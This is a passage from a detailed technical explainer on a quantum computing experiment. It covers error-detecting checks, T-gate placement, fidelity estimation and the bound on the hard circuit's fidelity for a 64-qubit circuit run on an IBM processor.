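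| After the first H gates | X₂ | none | Y, Z |
| After the first CZ | Z₁X₂ | X, Y | Y, Z |
| After the second H gates | X₁Z₂ | Y, Z | X, Y |
| After the second CZ | X₁ | Y, Z | none |

The ancilla interacts only once, and only with qubit 1, but the check detects errors on qubit 2 at four of the five positions because the circuit's gates spread the effects of those errors to qubit 1. For example, if noise flips qubit 2 at the input (an X error), the first H gate turns the X into a Z, which passes through the first CZ unchanged. The second H gate turns it back into an X, and the last CZ adds a Z on qubit 1. That Z reverses the value of X₁, so the ancilla's measurement gives 1.

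Each of the ten wires has three possible errors, making 30 in all. The check detects 14 of them. Of the other 16, six are harmless, such as a Z on either qubit at the input, and ten ruin the output state. The check misses any error on qubit 1 after the coupling to the ancilla. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari note the same weakness in larger circuits, where errors near the end tend to go undetected.

### Searching for good checks

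Both circuits ran on the IBM Boston processor, where most qubits have two or three neighbours. Along the ring, roughly every second qubit has a third neighbour that might serve as an ancilla. Martiel and colleagues accepted such a neighbour only if the CZ gate connecting it to the ring had an error rate below 0.51%. The ring they chose had 19 candidates.

The researchers required all of a check's operators to lie on the one data qubit next to its ancilla. Otherwise, the machine would need extra gates to move quantum states around the chip, and those gates would add errors.

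Even with this restriction, each data qubit has at least 2⁸⁴ valid checks. The 73 CZ layers divide the qubit's line into 74 stretches. On each stretch, a check may include an X, a Z, both (which amounts to a Y) or neither, so there are 148 yes-or-no choices. The validity condition imposes 64 equations, one for each qubit at the input, leaving at least 84 choices free.

Many of these checks are of little use, because a good check covers a large part of the circuit with few couplings to the ancilla. For example, a Z just before a CZ and another just after it always form a valid check, because CZ leaves Z unchanged, but this check covers only that one gate. A check chosen at random would cover much more of the circuit, but it would have an operator on about three-quarters of the stretches and so need some 55 couplings, each of which can cause errors of its own.

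No efficient general method is known for finding the smallest valid checks, so the researchers use a heuristic search. Their program takes a random half of the wires on the data qubit, picks two of them, and tries all nine ways of placing X, Y or Z on the pair. From each placement, it adds operators one at a time, choosing those that shorten the back-propagated string, until the set is valid or the attempt fails. A thousand rounds yield up to 9,000 candidate checks for each ancilla.

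The program then scores the candidates using a noise model in which any of 15 Pauli errors may follow each two-qubit gate. It sets an error's rate to zero if the candidate, or a check already chosen, would detect that error. The score is Γ = e^(2Σλ), where Σλ is the sum of the remaining error rates, and the program picks the candidate with the lowest score. Because the score treats errors one at a time, it doesn't account for pairs of errors that are each detectable alone but cancel in every check and so go undetected.

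Martiel and colleagues simulated 100 million runs after adding each check to see what it contributed. Some checks led to no additional rejected runs and slightly lowered the fidelity. The researchers attribute the loss to hook errors, which start on an ancilla and spread to the data. If noise flips an ancilla partway through its series of couplings, the remaining gates apply their operators in the wrong part of the superposition, and the data qubit receives an incomplete set of operators. A check that detects nothing new adds this risk without any benefit. The researchers removed such checks by hand and searched again until every remaining check was useful, which left 12 of the 19 ancillas.

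Those 12 checks use 308 two-qubit gates, so each ancilla interacts with its data qubit about 26 times on average. Together they detect 93% of first-order errors, meaning errors that occur alone. The first circuit's 27 checks detected 92%.

A few checks can cover much of the circuit because each detecting operator spreads around the ring when traced backwards, so many wires belong to several checks. One check can detect at most two of the three Pauli errors on a wire, but two checks with different Pauli operators on that wire detect all three. If one has an X and the other a Z, the first detects a Z error, the second detects an X error, and both detect a Y error. Discarding the runs that failed a check raised the reference circuit's measured fidelity 131-fold compared with a version without checks.

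### What "logical" means here

IBM (2026), in its press release, and the University of Chicago both called the first circuit's 70 data qubits "logical qubits", a term Martiel and colleagues also use in their technical supplement. The university described the experiment as one of the largest demonstrations of error correction so far.

In quantum codes, the number of logical qubits is usually the number of physical qubits minus the number of independent checks, which gives 97 − 27 = 70 for the first circuit. The term "logical qubit" can be accurate even when there are few checks. The iceberg code, for example, encodes n − 2 logical qubits in n physical qubits, and its two checks can detect any single-qubit error.

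The experiment's code gives less protection than the iceberg code. Physicists measure a code's protection by its distance, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can together damage the data without changing any check. A code needs a distance of at least 2 to detect every single error, and at least 3 to correct one. Martiel and colleagues write that their construction for the first circuit "approaches distance-2 error-detection behavior", but its distance is strictly 1, because some single errors damage the data without changing any check. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari acknowledge that their method offers no particular guarantee of distance.

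Each logical qubit here is a single physical qubit on the ring, whereas in a conventional code a logical qubit can survive the loss of one physical qubit. Its only protection is that most errors affecting it cause the run to be discarded.

### Where a T gate may go

Adding the checks before the T gates matters because hardly any useful checks would remain in a circuit that already had hundreds of T gates. A Pauli operator traced back through a T gate can become a sum of two operators, and the check then no longer works. Each T gate therefore adds another equation that a valid check must satisfy, and each independent equation halves the number of valid checks. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari found that this number shrinks exponentially as rotations are added.

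Martiel and colleagues instead choose the checks while the circuit is still Clifford. They then allow a T gate on a wire only if all 12 detecting operators have an I or a Z on that wire, and so commute with Z there.

The rule works because a T gate is a combination of doing nothing and applying a Z. Apart from an overall phase, which has no observable effect,

T = cos(π/8) I − i sin(π/8) Z,

with coefficients of about 0.92 and 0.38. If a Z on some wire would not change the result of any check, neither would this combination. The same reasoning allows a rotation by any other angle about the Z axis, and also X or Y rotations on wires where the checks would miss an X or a Y error.

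In the two-qubit example, the rule allows a T gate in six of the ten places:

- on either qubit at the input
- on qubit 1, just before or just after the first CZ
- on qubit 2, just before or just after the second CZ

A T gate in any of the other four places would disturb the check. One on qubit 2 just after the first CZ, for instance, would make even a perfect machine fail the check in about 15% of runs. Those runs would look the same as runs with errors, and discarding them would change the state the experiment was meant to sample.

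The example also shows why a doped circuit cannot have perfect checks. If a second ancilla checked X₂ at the end of the circuit, the two checks together would detect any single error that occurred before the couplings and damaged the output. But T gates could then go only at the input, where they have no effect. In larger circuits too, if every undetected Z error is harmless, a Z anywhere a T gate is allowed leaves the reference circuit's output unchanged, and a T gate there does nothing either. A T gate can have an effect only if some harmful Z error can pass the checks. The method therefore requires that some errors go undetected, which partly explains the 7% that do.

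### Removing T gates that have no effect

Five of the six allowed places in the example are redundant. At the input, a T gate leaves |0⟩ unchanged. On qubit 2 after the last CZ, it changes the phase of an amplitude but not its size, so it doesn't affect the probabilities of the strings. A T gate just before that CZ doesn't affect them either, because rotations about the Z axis pass through CZ gates unchanged. For the same reason, the two places on qubit 1 are equivalent, so only one is worth using.

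A T gate on qubit 1 after the first CZ leaves X₁ as a stabilizer of the output, and the check still gives 0. The gate turns the other stabilizer, X₂, into (X₂ + Y₂)/√2, so the output is no longer a stabilizer state. In a circuit this small, each of the four strings still has a probability of one quarter. The probabilities change only in a larger circuit, where later gates convert phase differences between amplitudes into differences in magnitude.

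For the full circuit, the program starts with all the allowed wires that directly follow a CZ. It then removes a T gate in three situations:

- The gate is equivalent to a Z-type rotation of the input, which has no effect on qubits in |0⟩, and it commutes with all the T gates before it.
- The gate is equivalent to a Z-type rotation just before measurement, and it commutes with all the T gates after it.
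- The gate is equivalent to another T gate, and it commutes with all those in between. The program then removes one of the two at random.

The commuting conditions are needed because a T gate that would have no effect by itself may have one when combined with others. The program repeats the process until it finds nothing more to remove.

Removing duplicate T gates keeps the T count accurate and also makes the circuit harder to simulate. Two equivalent T gates would combine into an S gate, which is a Clifford gate and does not add to the difficulty. Keeping only one of them leaves a rotation that a Clifford simulator cannot handle efficiently.

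In the revised circuit, 314 T gates remained, on about 7% of the 4,672 wires directly after CZ gates. Most layers have only a few, and the last few layers have more, as expected, since the checks tend to miss late errors. Tests on smaller circuits suggest that this uneven placement makes simulation only slightly easier. Placement makes no difference to the method that Manabe and colleagues used on the first circuit.

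### Why there can be so many

Earlier proposals for making Clifford circuits hard to simulate put the non-Clifford operations at the start or end of the circuit, by preparing the qubits in special states or measuring them along unusual axes. With one such operation per qubit, a 64-qubit circuit would have 64. Martiel and colleagues report that existing programs can calculate output probabilities for circuits with around 75 T gates, so the earlier schemes would need many more qubits to get beyond that range.

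With spacetime codes, T gates can go inside the circuit. A circuit with n qubits and about n layers has on the order of n² wires. If the checks leave a fixed share of these wires available for T gates, the number of T gates also grows as n². Doubling both the width and the depth would then quadruple the number of T gates, whereas it would only double the number in the earlier schemes.

The number of T gates could grow as n², but two circuits of similar size are not enough to confirm this. The first circuit had nearly seven T gates per qubit, and the revised one has about five. If designers of larger circuits added enough checks to detect a growing share of the errors, a shrinking share of the wires would be available for T gates, and the number of T gates would grow more slowly than n². Growth could also be slower because the T gates are concentrated in the last layers, and a fixed number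 of well-filled layers would contribute T gates only in proportion to n.

### Z rotations in software

Noise on the T gates would be especially damaging, because the checks cannot detect a Z error at a T gate's location. The researchers avoid most of this risk by choosing rotations about the Z axis, which the machine can perform without acting on the qubit.

On superconducting qubits, single-qubit gates are microwave pulses that rotate the qubit. The strength and length of a pulse determine the angle of the rotation, and its phase determines the axis. A pulse with phase 0 rotates the qubit about the X axis, and one shifted by a quarter of a cycle rotates it about the Y axis. McKay, Wood and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Z-Gates for Quantum Computing*, explain how this allows a change of reference to replace a physical rotation about the Z axis. The control software shifts the phase of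 all later pulses, which turns the X and Y axes instead of the qubit. For a T gate, the shift is an eighth of a cycle.

In symbols, let X(θ) be a pulse that rotates the qubit by θ about the X axis. The same pulse with its phase shifted by φ has the effect

Z(−φ) X(θ) Z(φ),

where the operations take place from right to left. The qubit therefore behaves as if it had gone through the rotation Z(φ) before the pulse. The leftover Z(−φ) stays in the software's records as a shift for the pulses that follow. CZ gates do not interfere with it, because they commute with rotations about the Z axis. At the end of the circuit, it has no effect on a measurement of 0 or 1.

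A gate of this kind takes no time and uses no pulse, so it avoids errors from a badly calibrated pulse or from the qubit decaying during the gate. McKay and colleagues tested the S gate, which uses the same mechanism, by inserting it repeatedly into random gate sequences that should return the qubit to its initial state. They estimated its error at (−1.7 ± 1.0) × 10⁻⁵, with a possible systematic error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁵. An actual error rate cannot be negative, but the estimate is consistent with zero given these uncertainties. Their ordinary gates, made with pulses, had an error of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Martiel and colleagues say the only remaining imperfection comes from the clock that defines the reference, and they put it below 10⁻⁸.

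The difference matters because the circuit has 314 T gates. Pulses on IBM Boston's data qubits had an average error of 0.021% at the start of the main experiment. If every T gate needed one such pulse, each run would have about a 6% chance of at least one pulse error.

Software rotations also make the two circuits easier to compare. The researchers put an adjustable Z rotation at every doping site and set its angle to zero for the reference circuit or to an eighth of a turn for the doped one. Both circuits have the same sequence and timing of operations, and differ only in the phases and strengths of some pulses.

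A T gate adds no error of its own, but it might slightly change the error of a neighbouring gate. The shifted phase makes the next pulse take the qubit along a different path, and the noise during that pulse can depend on the path. Martiel and colleagues mention that this can spoil the repeated pulses that protect idle qubits, but they neglect the effect for their random circuits.

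## Running the experiment and measuring the reference circuit

The revised circuit, including its 12 checks, uses 76 qubits of the IBM Boston processor and has 2,644 CZ gates. At the average error rates of these gates, about 1% of runs would have no CZ errors. Qubits can also lose their state while idle or be misread at the end.

### Choosing and calibrating the qubits

To keep errors low, Martiel and colleagues first tested the whole chip. They ruled out qubits with a single-qubit gate error above 0.5% or a readout error above 2.5%. They also ruled out connections whose CZ gate had an error above 1% or took longer than 98 nanoseconds (the standard is 68). Among the remaining qubits, they looked for the nine layouts with the lowest predicted error and the most room for ancillas. They then tested these nine again, because neighbouring gates disturb each other when they run at the same time,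 which changes their error rates.

Before each experiment, the researchers recalibrated the control pulses. They adjusted an electrode at each qubit to weaken the qubit's coupling to microscopic defects in the chip, which drain its energy. They calibrated CZ gates in simultaneous batches, so that the settings allowed for disturbance from other gates. The control signal for a CZ gate takes time to die away, so if another CZ follows soon after, the qubits turn slightly too far about the Z axis. The researchers measured this effect and added small Z rotations to cancel it.

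After calibration, CZ gates between data qubits had an average error of 0.18%, ranging from 0.07% to 0.61%. Readout errors on the data qubits averaged 0.43%.

Besides the 12 checks, the researchers measured unused qubits next to the circuit and discarded runs in which the results suggested correlated errors. This typically raised the fidelity by 10% and removed 15% of the runs that would otherwise have been kept.

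### Mixing the circuits together

The main experiment lasted about five hours, long enough for a superconducting processor to drift. If the researchers had run the reference circuit first and the hard circuit afterwards, the two might have had different amounts of noise, so they divided the work into 100 batches and ran every variant of the circuit in each batch, in random order. They also made 50 versions of each variant with randomised gates, a technique called Pauli twirling that makes errors behave like random Pauli operators. Each batch used five of these versions, and every ten batches covered all 50 once.

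The share of runs that passed the checks fell during the experiment by more than chance would explain, possibly because of calibration drift or changes in the defects. Because the variants were mixed, the decline affected all of them similarly.

### Direct fidelity estimation

The researchers measured the reference circuit with direct fidelity estimation (DFE). *Direct Fidelity Estimation from Few Pauli Measurements* (Flammia and Liu, 2011) introduced one form of the method, and another group published a similar one the same year. DFE needs no noise model, and it needs few measurements for stabilizer states.

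A stabilizer state of n qubits has n independent stabilizers. Multiplying them in every combination gives 2ⁿ stabilizers. For the two-qubit state with the stabilizers X⊗Z and Z⊗X, the other two are their product Y⊗Y and the identity I⊗I, which does nothing. If the state is correct, all four have the value +1. A Z error on the first qubit changes X⊗Z and Y⊗Y to −1 and leaves the other two at +1, so the average of the four is 0.

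The same happens with any number of qubits. A Pauli error that damages the state reverses exactly half of the 2ⁿ stabilizers, and one that leaves the state unchanged reverses none. The average is therefore 0 for a damaged state and 1 for a correct one. If the machine produces the correct state in 38% of runs, the average over many runs is 0.38, which is also the fidelity. In general,

F = (1/2ⁿ) × (sum of ⟨S⟩ over all 2ⁿ stabilizers S),

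where ⟨S⟩ is the average result of measuring S. The formula holds for any kind of noise, because the average of all the stabilizers of |ψ⟩ is the operator |ψ⟩⟨ψ|, the ideal test for that state.

Nobody can measure all 2⁶⁴ stabilizers of the reference circuit's output, so the researchers measured a random sample:

1. For each of the 64 independent stabilizers, toss a coin, and multiply together those that come up heads.
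2. Run the reference circuit, then apply a single-qubit Clifford gate wherever the product has an X or a Y, which turns that letter into a Z.
3. Read all the qubits. On each qubit where the product has a letter other than I, count a 0 as +1 and a 1 as −1. Multiply these values together, and reverse the result if the stabilizer has a minus sign.
4. Average the results of the kept runs for each stabilizer, and then average over the stabilizers.

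The coin tosses are essential. Measuring only the 64 independent stabilizers would be simpler, but a Z error on one qubit of a graph state can reverse the sign of just one of them. The state would then have a fidelity of 0, but the stabilizers would still average 62/64, or 0.97.

The number of stabilizers needed does not grow with the number of qubits, because each stabilizer's average lies between −1 and +1 however large the circuit is. Similarly, the precision of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly on the size of the country. Hoeffding's inequality shows that measuring L randomly chosen stabilizers overestimates the fidelity by more than ε with probability at most e^(−Lε²/2), regardless of the number of qubits.

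DFE loses this advantage when a circuit has many T gates. The state then depends on an exponentially large number of Pauli strings, most with averages close to zero. Estimating such small averages accurately takes far more runs, so the researchers could use DFE on the reference circuit but not on the hard circuit.

### The measured fidelity

The researchers chose 80 stabilizers and ran the reference circuit 250,000 times for each, or 20 million times in all. They kept 0.0383% of the runs. The fidelity was 0.38, with a standard error of 0.01.

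This error can be checked from the number of results. The 20 million runs leave about 7,700 results, each +1 or −1. Results that average 0.38 have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.38²), or about 0.92. Dividing by √7,700 gives a standard error of 0.0105.

This calculation assumes that all the stabilizers have similar averages. In principle, 69% of them could have the value +1 and the other 31% the value −1, and the overall average would still be 0.38. A sample of 80 would then have a standard error of about 0.10. The researchers' error was 0.01, which implies that the averages they measured were much closer together. However, their error estimate relies on a normal approximation, which assumes that the remaining stabilizers vary about as much as the 80 they measured.

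Hoeffding's inequality does not require this assumption. For 80 stabilizers and 95% confidence, it allows a margin of √(2 ln 20 / 80), or 0.27, which leaves a fidelity of at least 0.11. Martiel and colleagues report this as a worst case. Reducing the margin to 0.03 would take about 6,700 stabilizers. *Optimizing resource bounds in direct fidelity estimation* (Barel, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) shows that such worst-case limits can be much too cautious when they ignore the structure of realistic noise. The true fidelity is therefore probably far above 0.11, but 0.11 is the figure for readers who do not accept the normal approximation, on which the published minimum of 0.349 for the hard circuit depends.

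### Correcting for readout errors

Some of the missing fidelity comes from the final measurement rather than the circuit. A single misread qubit flips a stabilizer's result if the stabilizer has a letter other than I on that qubit. A typical random stabilizer has one on about 48 of the 64 qubits. With a readout error of 0.43% per qubit, misreadings alone would reduce the stabilizer's average to about two-thirds of its true value.

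To correct for readout errors, the researchers mixed in a calibration circuit whose readings they knew in advance. For each stabilizer, they calculated the factor by which readout errors shrink the average, then divided the measured average by it. The corrected fidelity is 0.55(2). The ratio of 0.38 to 0.55 is 0.69, close to the two-thirds expected from the error rates of the individual qubits.

The corrected figure is a better estimate of the state just before measurement, but it depends on the calibration and a model of readout noise. The researchers derived the minimum for the hard circuit from the uncorrected 0.38, which is the more cautious choice.

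### How long it took

The main text gives 14.5 minutes for the 1,389 samples from the hard circuit, rounded to 14 minutes in one place, but the results table in the supplement gives 972 seconds, or 16.2 minutes. The standard 250-microsecond pauses between the 3.5 million runs add up to about 14.6 minutes, so the 14.5-minute figure probably leaves out the time spent running and measuring the circuit.

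The first circuit also took about 3.5 million runs, and Manabe and colleagues give its time as 16.1 minutes. The apparent saving of a minute and a half between the two experiments may therefore come only from a difference in how the time was counted.

The runs of the hard circuit were scattered over the five hours, not done in one uninterrupted quarter of an hour. Each time in the results table is a share of the total time, in proportion to the number of runs.

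Measuring the reference circuit, which provided the evidence for the fidelity, took 5,551 seconds (about 93 minutes), nearly six times as long as collecting the samples. The researchers used two more Clifford versions as tests, and these took another 93 minutes each.

### What post-selection gained and cost

In a separate experiment, the researchers ran the reference circuit without checks and measured 1,000 stabilizers. Its fidelity was 0.0029(5), so the fidelity with checks was 131 times higher. Given the uncertainty in the lower fidelity, the true factor could easily be 110 or 160.

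Martiel and colleagues report that the checks reduced the sampling rate 990-fold. The circuit with checks needed 2,600 runs for each one kept, but the reduction is smaller than that because the circuit without checks also discarded the runs that failed the test for correlated errors, and only 41% passed.

Fidelity can be read here as the share of kept runs that gave the correct state, which makes it possible to compare the two versions:

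| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs kept per million | 407,000 | 383 |
| Of these, correct | about 1,200 | about 150 |
| Share correct | 0.3% | 38% |

Adding the checks reduced the number of correct runs to about an eighth, partly because the extra gates cause errors. But without the checks, the correct runs are mixed in with hundreds of times as many bad ones. In cross-entropy benchmarking, the number of samples needed to distinguish a machine from random guessing grows as 1/F², where F is the fidelity. The 131-fold rise in fidelity therefore reduces that number about 17,000-fold, which far outweighs the 990-fold drop in sampling rate.

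The researchers also express the gain as an effective error rate per gate. In their simulations, the rate for a CZ gate in the kept runs is 2 × 10⁻⁴, about a tenth of the physical rate. Elsewhere in the supplement, they give 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, the rate at which 2,500 gates would reduce the fidelity to 0.38. That calculation attributes all the lost fidelity to the gates, including the part due to readout. Using the corrected fidelity of 0.55 instead gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is close to the simulated rate.

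In their 2025 experiments, Martiel and Javadi-Abhari raised the fidelity of a 50-qubit Clifford circuit with 2,450 CZ gates by a factor of 236, but they kept only one run in 43,000. With the revised circuit, which has a similar number of gates, the share of runs kept was about 16 times as large. Keeping so few runs is practical only on a fast machine in either case. IBM Boston completes a run in less than a third of a millisecond, and Martiel and colleagues note that even after post-selection, superconducting processors are still faster than trapped-ion or neutral-atom processors.

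### Why the cost limits larger circuits

The chance that a run has no errors falls exponentially with the number of places where errors can occur. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari explain that without error correction, a machine whose unprotected circuit has fidelity F needs at least 1/F times as many runs as a perfect machine to produce the same number of good samples. For a fidelity of 0.0029, that is about 345 times as many.

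If a circuit twice as large behaved like two copies of the revised circuit, each with its own 12 checks, about one run in seven million would pass. At the present speed, that would yield one kept sample every half hour. The fidelity of the kept runs would be only 0.38², or about 0.14.

Using fewer checks would keep more runs, but a smaller share of them would be correct. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), who also report a classical simulation of the revised circuit, point out in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* that if errors are independent, at least one run in 2ʳ passes r checks, however large the circuit is. This is because a run with several errors passes whenever their effects on the checks cancel. The fidelity of the kept runs does fall as the circuit grows. With 12 checks in all, at least one run in 4,096 of the doubled circuit would still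 pass, but fewer than one in ten thousand of the passing runs would be correct.

The revised experiment kept one run in 2,600, which was already near this floor. This suggests that many of the kept runs had several errors that cancelled in the checks. The program that selected the checks did not allow for such cancellations.

Better gates would allow larger circuits, but there would still be a limit. If every error rate were halved, a circuit with twice as many places for errors would have about the same chance of an error-free run as the present one. Circuits larger than that would again need either exponentially more runs or a machine that corrects errors during the computation.

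## Deriving a minimum fidelity for the hard circuit

The measured fidelity of 0.38 belongs to the reference circuit. Martiel and colleagues get from there to the doped circuit with an inequality:

F₂ ≥ F₁ − Pr(harmless fault | accepted).

F₁ is the fidelity of the reference circuit's kept runs, and F₂ is the same quantity for the doped circuit. A fault here means the combination of all the Pauli errors in one run, and it is accepted if it passes every check. The last term is therefore the share of the reference circuit's kept runs in which errors occurred but left the output state unchanged.

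Every quantity on the right-hand side concerns the reference circuit, which a laptop can simulate. The same inequality holds for any number of T gates, and for Z rotations by any other angle, as long as these gates are placed where the checks allow them.

### The proof

The proof begins with the runs that the checks reject. A Pauli error remains a Pauli string as it propagates through a Clifford circuit. At a T gate, an I or a Z also passes through unchanged, but an X or a Y leaves an extra quarter-turn about the Z axis. These quarter-turns can change the output state in complicated ways, but they cannot change the result of a check, because T gates occur only where a Z commutes with every detecting operator. Any fault therefore produces the same syndrome in both circuits. If the noise is also the same, both circuits keep the same share of runs, with the same mixture of faults.

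Let p₀ be the share of kept runs without any error, and let p_H be the share with a harmless fault. In all the other kept runs, the fault is harmful. Because the reference circuit's output is a stabilizer state, a harmful fault leaves no overlap with the intended state and contributes nothing to the fidelity, so

F₁ = p₀ + p_H.

In the doped circuit these shares are the same, but the contributions are not. A run without errors still gives exactly the intended state. A run with a fault gives a state whose overlap with the intended one may be anything from 0 to 1. Faults that were harmful in the reference circuit contributed 0 there, so they can only raise F₂ relative to F₁. Faults that were harmless contributed 1, so they can only lower it. In the worst case they all contribute 0, which leaves

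F₂ ≥ p₀ = F₁ − p_H.

This part is a proof. It assumes that the errors are Pauli errors, both circuits have the same noise, and the T gates add no noise of their own.

### The two-qubit example again

The two-qubit circuit used earlier to illustrate the checks ends with both qubits in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, usually written |+⟩. Suppose an X error hits qubit 2 at the very end. The check on qubit 1 does not detect it, but the error is harmless because it exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩, which leaves |+⟩ unchanged.

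Now suppose a T gate acts on qubit 2 just before the error. On the sphere that represents one qubit, |+⟩ lies on the X axis, and the T gate moves it an eighth of a turn towards the Y axis. The X error is a half-turn about the X axis, so it moves the state to an eighth of a turn on the other side of that axis. The actual state is a quarter-turn away from the intended one, and their overlap is cos²(45°), or 1/2.

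Without the T gate, a Y error in the same place turns |+⟩ into the opposite point on the sphere, which has no overlap with |+⟩. With the T gate, this error also leaves the state a quarter-turn from the intended one, so the overlap rises from 0 to 1/2.

Suppose 90% of the kept runs have no error, 6% have this X error and 4% have this Y error. The reference circuit's fidelity is 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.96, and the doped circuit's is 0.90 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.95. The inequality guarantees only 0.96 − 0.06 = 0.90 for the doped circuit, because it allows for the worst case, in which runs with either error add nothing to that circuit's fidelity.

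The real construction would remove this T gate because it commutes with the readout. It would keep the T gate on qubit 1 after the first CZ. That gate happens to produce the same output state in such a small circuit, so it makes the same X error harmful.

### Why harmless faults are rare

Tracing a fault back to the start of the circuit shows whether it is harmless. Each error becomes a Pauli string on the input, and the fault is harmless only if the product of these strings consists of Is and Zs, as with a valid check. For the revised circuit, the X parts must cancel on all 64 qubits.

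The random S gates make this unlikely. An X or Y that passes through an S gate on its way back gains an extra Z, and the layers beyond spread the difference to other qubits. A fault that is harmless in one circuit will therefore usually be harmful in another circuit generated by different coin tosses. The exceptions are faults whose effects pass through few S gates on the way back, which the researchers expect only at the edges of the circuit.

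Martiel and colleagues estimate how often faults are harmless in a circuit with n qubits and about n layers. A single error is harmless only near the input, which contains on the order of n of the circuit's n² possible error locations, so about 1/n of single errors are harmless. With two or more errors, all but the last can be anywhere, but the last must cancel the combined X pattern of the others. If only a few locations produce any given pattern, about 1/n² of these combinations are harmless. With many errors, the combined pattern resembles n random bits, which are all 0 with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for 64 qubits.

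This counting argument is part of the theorem's proof, but it has gaps. The researchers assume that few places share a pattern, and they write that the patterns of many errors are "expected to mix". Even if both steps were rigorous, they would only show how the share shrinks as circuits grow and would not give a figure for 64 qubits.

The researchers obtained the figure by simulating many noise models with different strengths and mixes of X, Y and Z errors. In each trial, a program draws a random set of Pauli errors and discards the set if any detecting operator anticommutes with it. Otherwise, the program checks whether the set leaves the reference circuit's output unchanged. This doesn't require the amplitudes of the hard circuit. Across the noise models, the largest share of harmless faults among accepted runs was 0.010(1) for the revised circuit and 0.013(1) for the first.

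Taking the largest value is a sensible precaution because the share does not rise steadily with the noise. When noise is very weak, most kept runs have no errors, and when it is strong, runs have so many errors that the errors almost never cancel out. Simulations of circuits of different sizes also show the share becoming exponentially small past a certain noise level. Using the largest value means the researchers do not need to know the exact noise level of IBM Boston. They do need the real noise to resemble one of the models in the sweep, which the theorem does not ensure.

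### From 0.38 to 0.349

For the published minimum, the researchers take the lower 97.5% confidence limit of the measured fidelity, 0.38(1), and the upper 97.5% limit of the largest simulated loss, 0.010(1). Each limit is 1.96 standard errors from the estimate:

- lowest plausible F₁: 0.38 − 1.96 × 0.01 = 0.3604
- highest plausible loss: 0.010 + 1.96 × 0.001 = 0.0120
- minimum for F₂: 0.3604 − 0.0120 = 0.3484

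These rounded inputs give 0.348, and the published 0.349 presumably comes from unrounded ones. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%. The same calculation for the first circuit, with a fidelity of 0.32(1), gives 0.285, while the published value is 0.284.

Most of the deduction comes from the sampling error in F₁ rather than from harmless faults, so the choice of statistical method matters more than the theorem's correction. Using the worst-case limit of 0.11 on the reference circuit's fidelity gives a minimum of about 0.10 for the hard circuit, while using the readout-corrected fidelity of 0.55(2) would give about 0.50.

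### Noise on the T gates

The inequality requires noiseless T gates, and Martiel and colleagues support this assumption by comparing acceptance rates. Suppose each T gate adds an X, Y or Z error, each with probability ε. If a check has a Z at the gate's location, it detects the X and Y errors but misses the Z error. With k such T gates, the acceptance rate should fall in proportion to 2εk. They observed no fall. The reference circuit passed in 0.0383(7)% of runs and the doped circuit in 0.040(1)%, so they conclude that ε is close to zero.

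The comparison is less sensitive than it sounds. The two rates together have an uncertainty of about 3%. If every T gate had the error of an ordinary microwave pulse, about 6% of runs would contain such an error, and the checks would miss many of these errors. The checks miss every Z error and, in some places, X and Y errors too. Qiu and colleagues examined all the locations directly after a CZ between data qubits in the first circuit, whose checks are public. The rule allows a T gate at 454 of these locations, and no check acts at 191 of those 454.

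The physical argument, that software rotations involve no pulse that could go wrong, is stronger. Even if the T gates had the error rate of an ordinary pulse, the minimum fidelity would fall only from 0.349 to roughly 0.33.

### Turning other errors into Pauli errors

A common fault in real gates is turning a qubit slightly too far, by the same small angle each time. Physicists call this a coherent error. Gates do not usually fail by applying an X or Z at random.

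An unwanted rotation by an angle θ about the Z axis equals

cos(θ/2) I − i sin(θ/2) Z,

a superposition of no error and a Z error. Tested alone, it behaves like a Z error with probability sin²(θ/2), or about θ²/4 for small angles. Two such rotations in a row add up to 2θ, which makes the probability about four times as high. Two random Z errors would only double it. If the second rotation goes the other way, the two cancel completely. This is interference, and it depends on what happens between the errors. Inserting T gates could change it, so the noise might do more damage in the doped circuit than in the reference circuit.

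Pauli twirling removes the interference by randomising the signs of the errors. The control software puts a random Pauli string before a CZ gate and, after the gate, the string that undoes it. The two strings have no effect on a perfect machine, but on a real one they flip the sign of any error between them that anticommutes with the random string. In the example, a random X or Y on the qubit reverses the unwanted rotation, so the rotation is θ in half the versions of the circuit and −θ in the other half. Averaging over all versions gives exactly the same result as a Z error with probability sin²(θ/2).

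The same reasoning works for a whole circuit. One can write its noise as a superposition of fault paths E, each with an amplitude c_E. Twirling multiplies each amplitude by +1 or −1. For any two different paths, the product of their signs is positive as often as negative, so their interference averages to zero. Each path then occurs with probability |c_E|².

Martiel and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for coherent errors without twirling. If both circuits have the same acceptance rate, then

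F₂ ≥ F₁ − p_H − Γ,

where p_H now stands for the sum of |c_E|² over the harmless paths, divided by the acceptance rate. The extra term Γ is the difference between the two circuits' interference, again divided by the acceptance rate. When the acceptance rates differ, the ratio between them multiplies F₁.

This second theorem gives an exact term, Γ, for the effect coherent errors could have, but it does not limit the size of that effect. Calculating Γ for the hard circuit would require overlaps that are as hard to compute as the circuit itself. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows what twirling has to remove. To test whether the minimum would hold if twirling were imperfect, the researchers simulated a circuit with 16 qubits, 16 layers and two checks. Its fidelity after doping stayed above the minimum even with coherent errors and no twirling. They attribute this to the random gates,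 which scramble the errors much as twirling does.

The experiment only approximated twirling. Exact twirling averages over every combination of random strings, with 16 choices for each of more than 2,600 CZ gates, but the researchers used 50 combinations. For each stabilizer measurement, they ran each combination 5,000 times. On average, about two of those runs passed the post-selection checks, and for at least one stabilizer, 14 of the 50 combinations had none that passed. The remaining bias depends on the number of different combinations, so more runs of the same ones would not remove it.

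The researchers also twirled each CZ gate separately instead of the usual practice of twirling a whole layer at once. Twirling by layers would have added many single-qubit gates, especially on the ancillas, where errors can spread to the data. They acknowledge that gate-by-gate twirling may not adequately suppress disturbances between distant qubits. The Pauli assumption, which the experiment was designed to meet, is therefore a good approximation but not exactly true of the machine.

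### The same noise in both circuits

The noise must not depend on which circuit the machine is running. The proof relies on the reference and doped circuits having the same noise, and the argument that harmless faults are rare relies on the noise being independent of the random choice of S gates.

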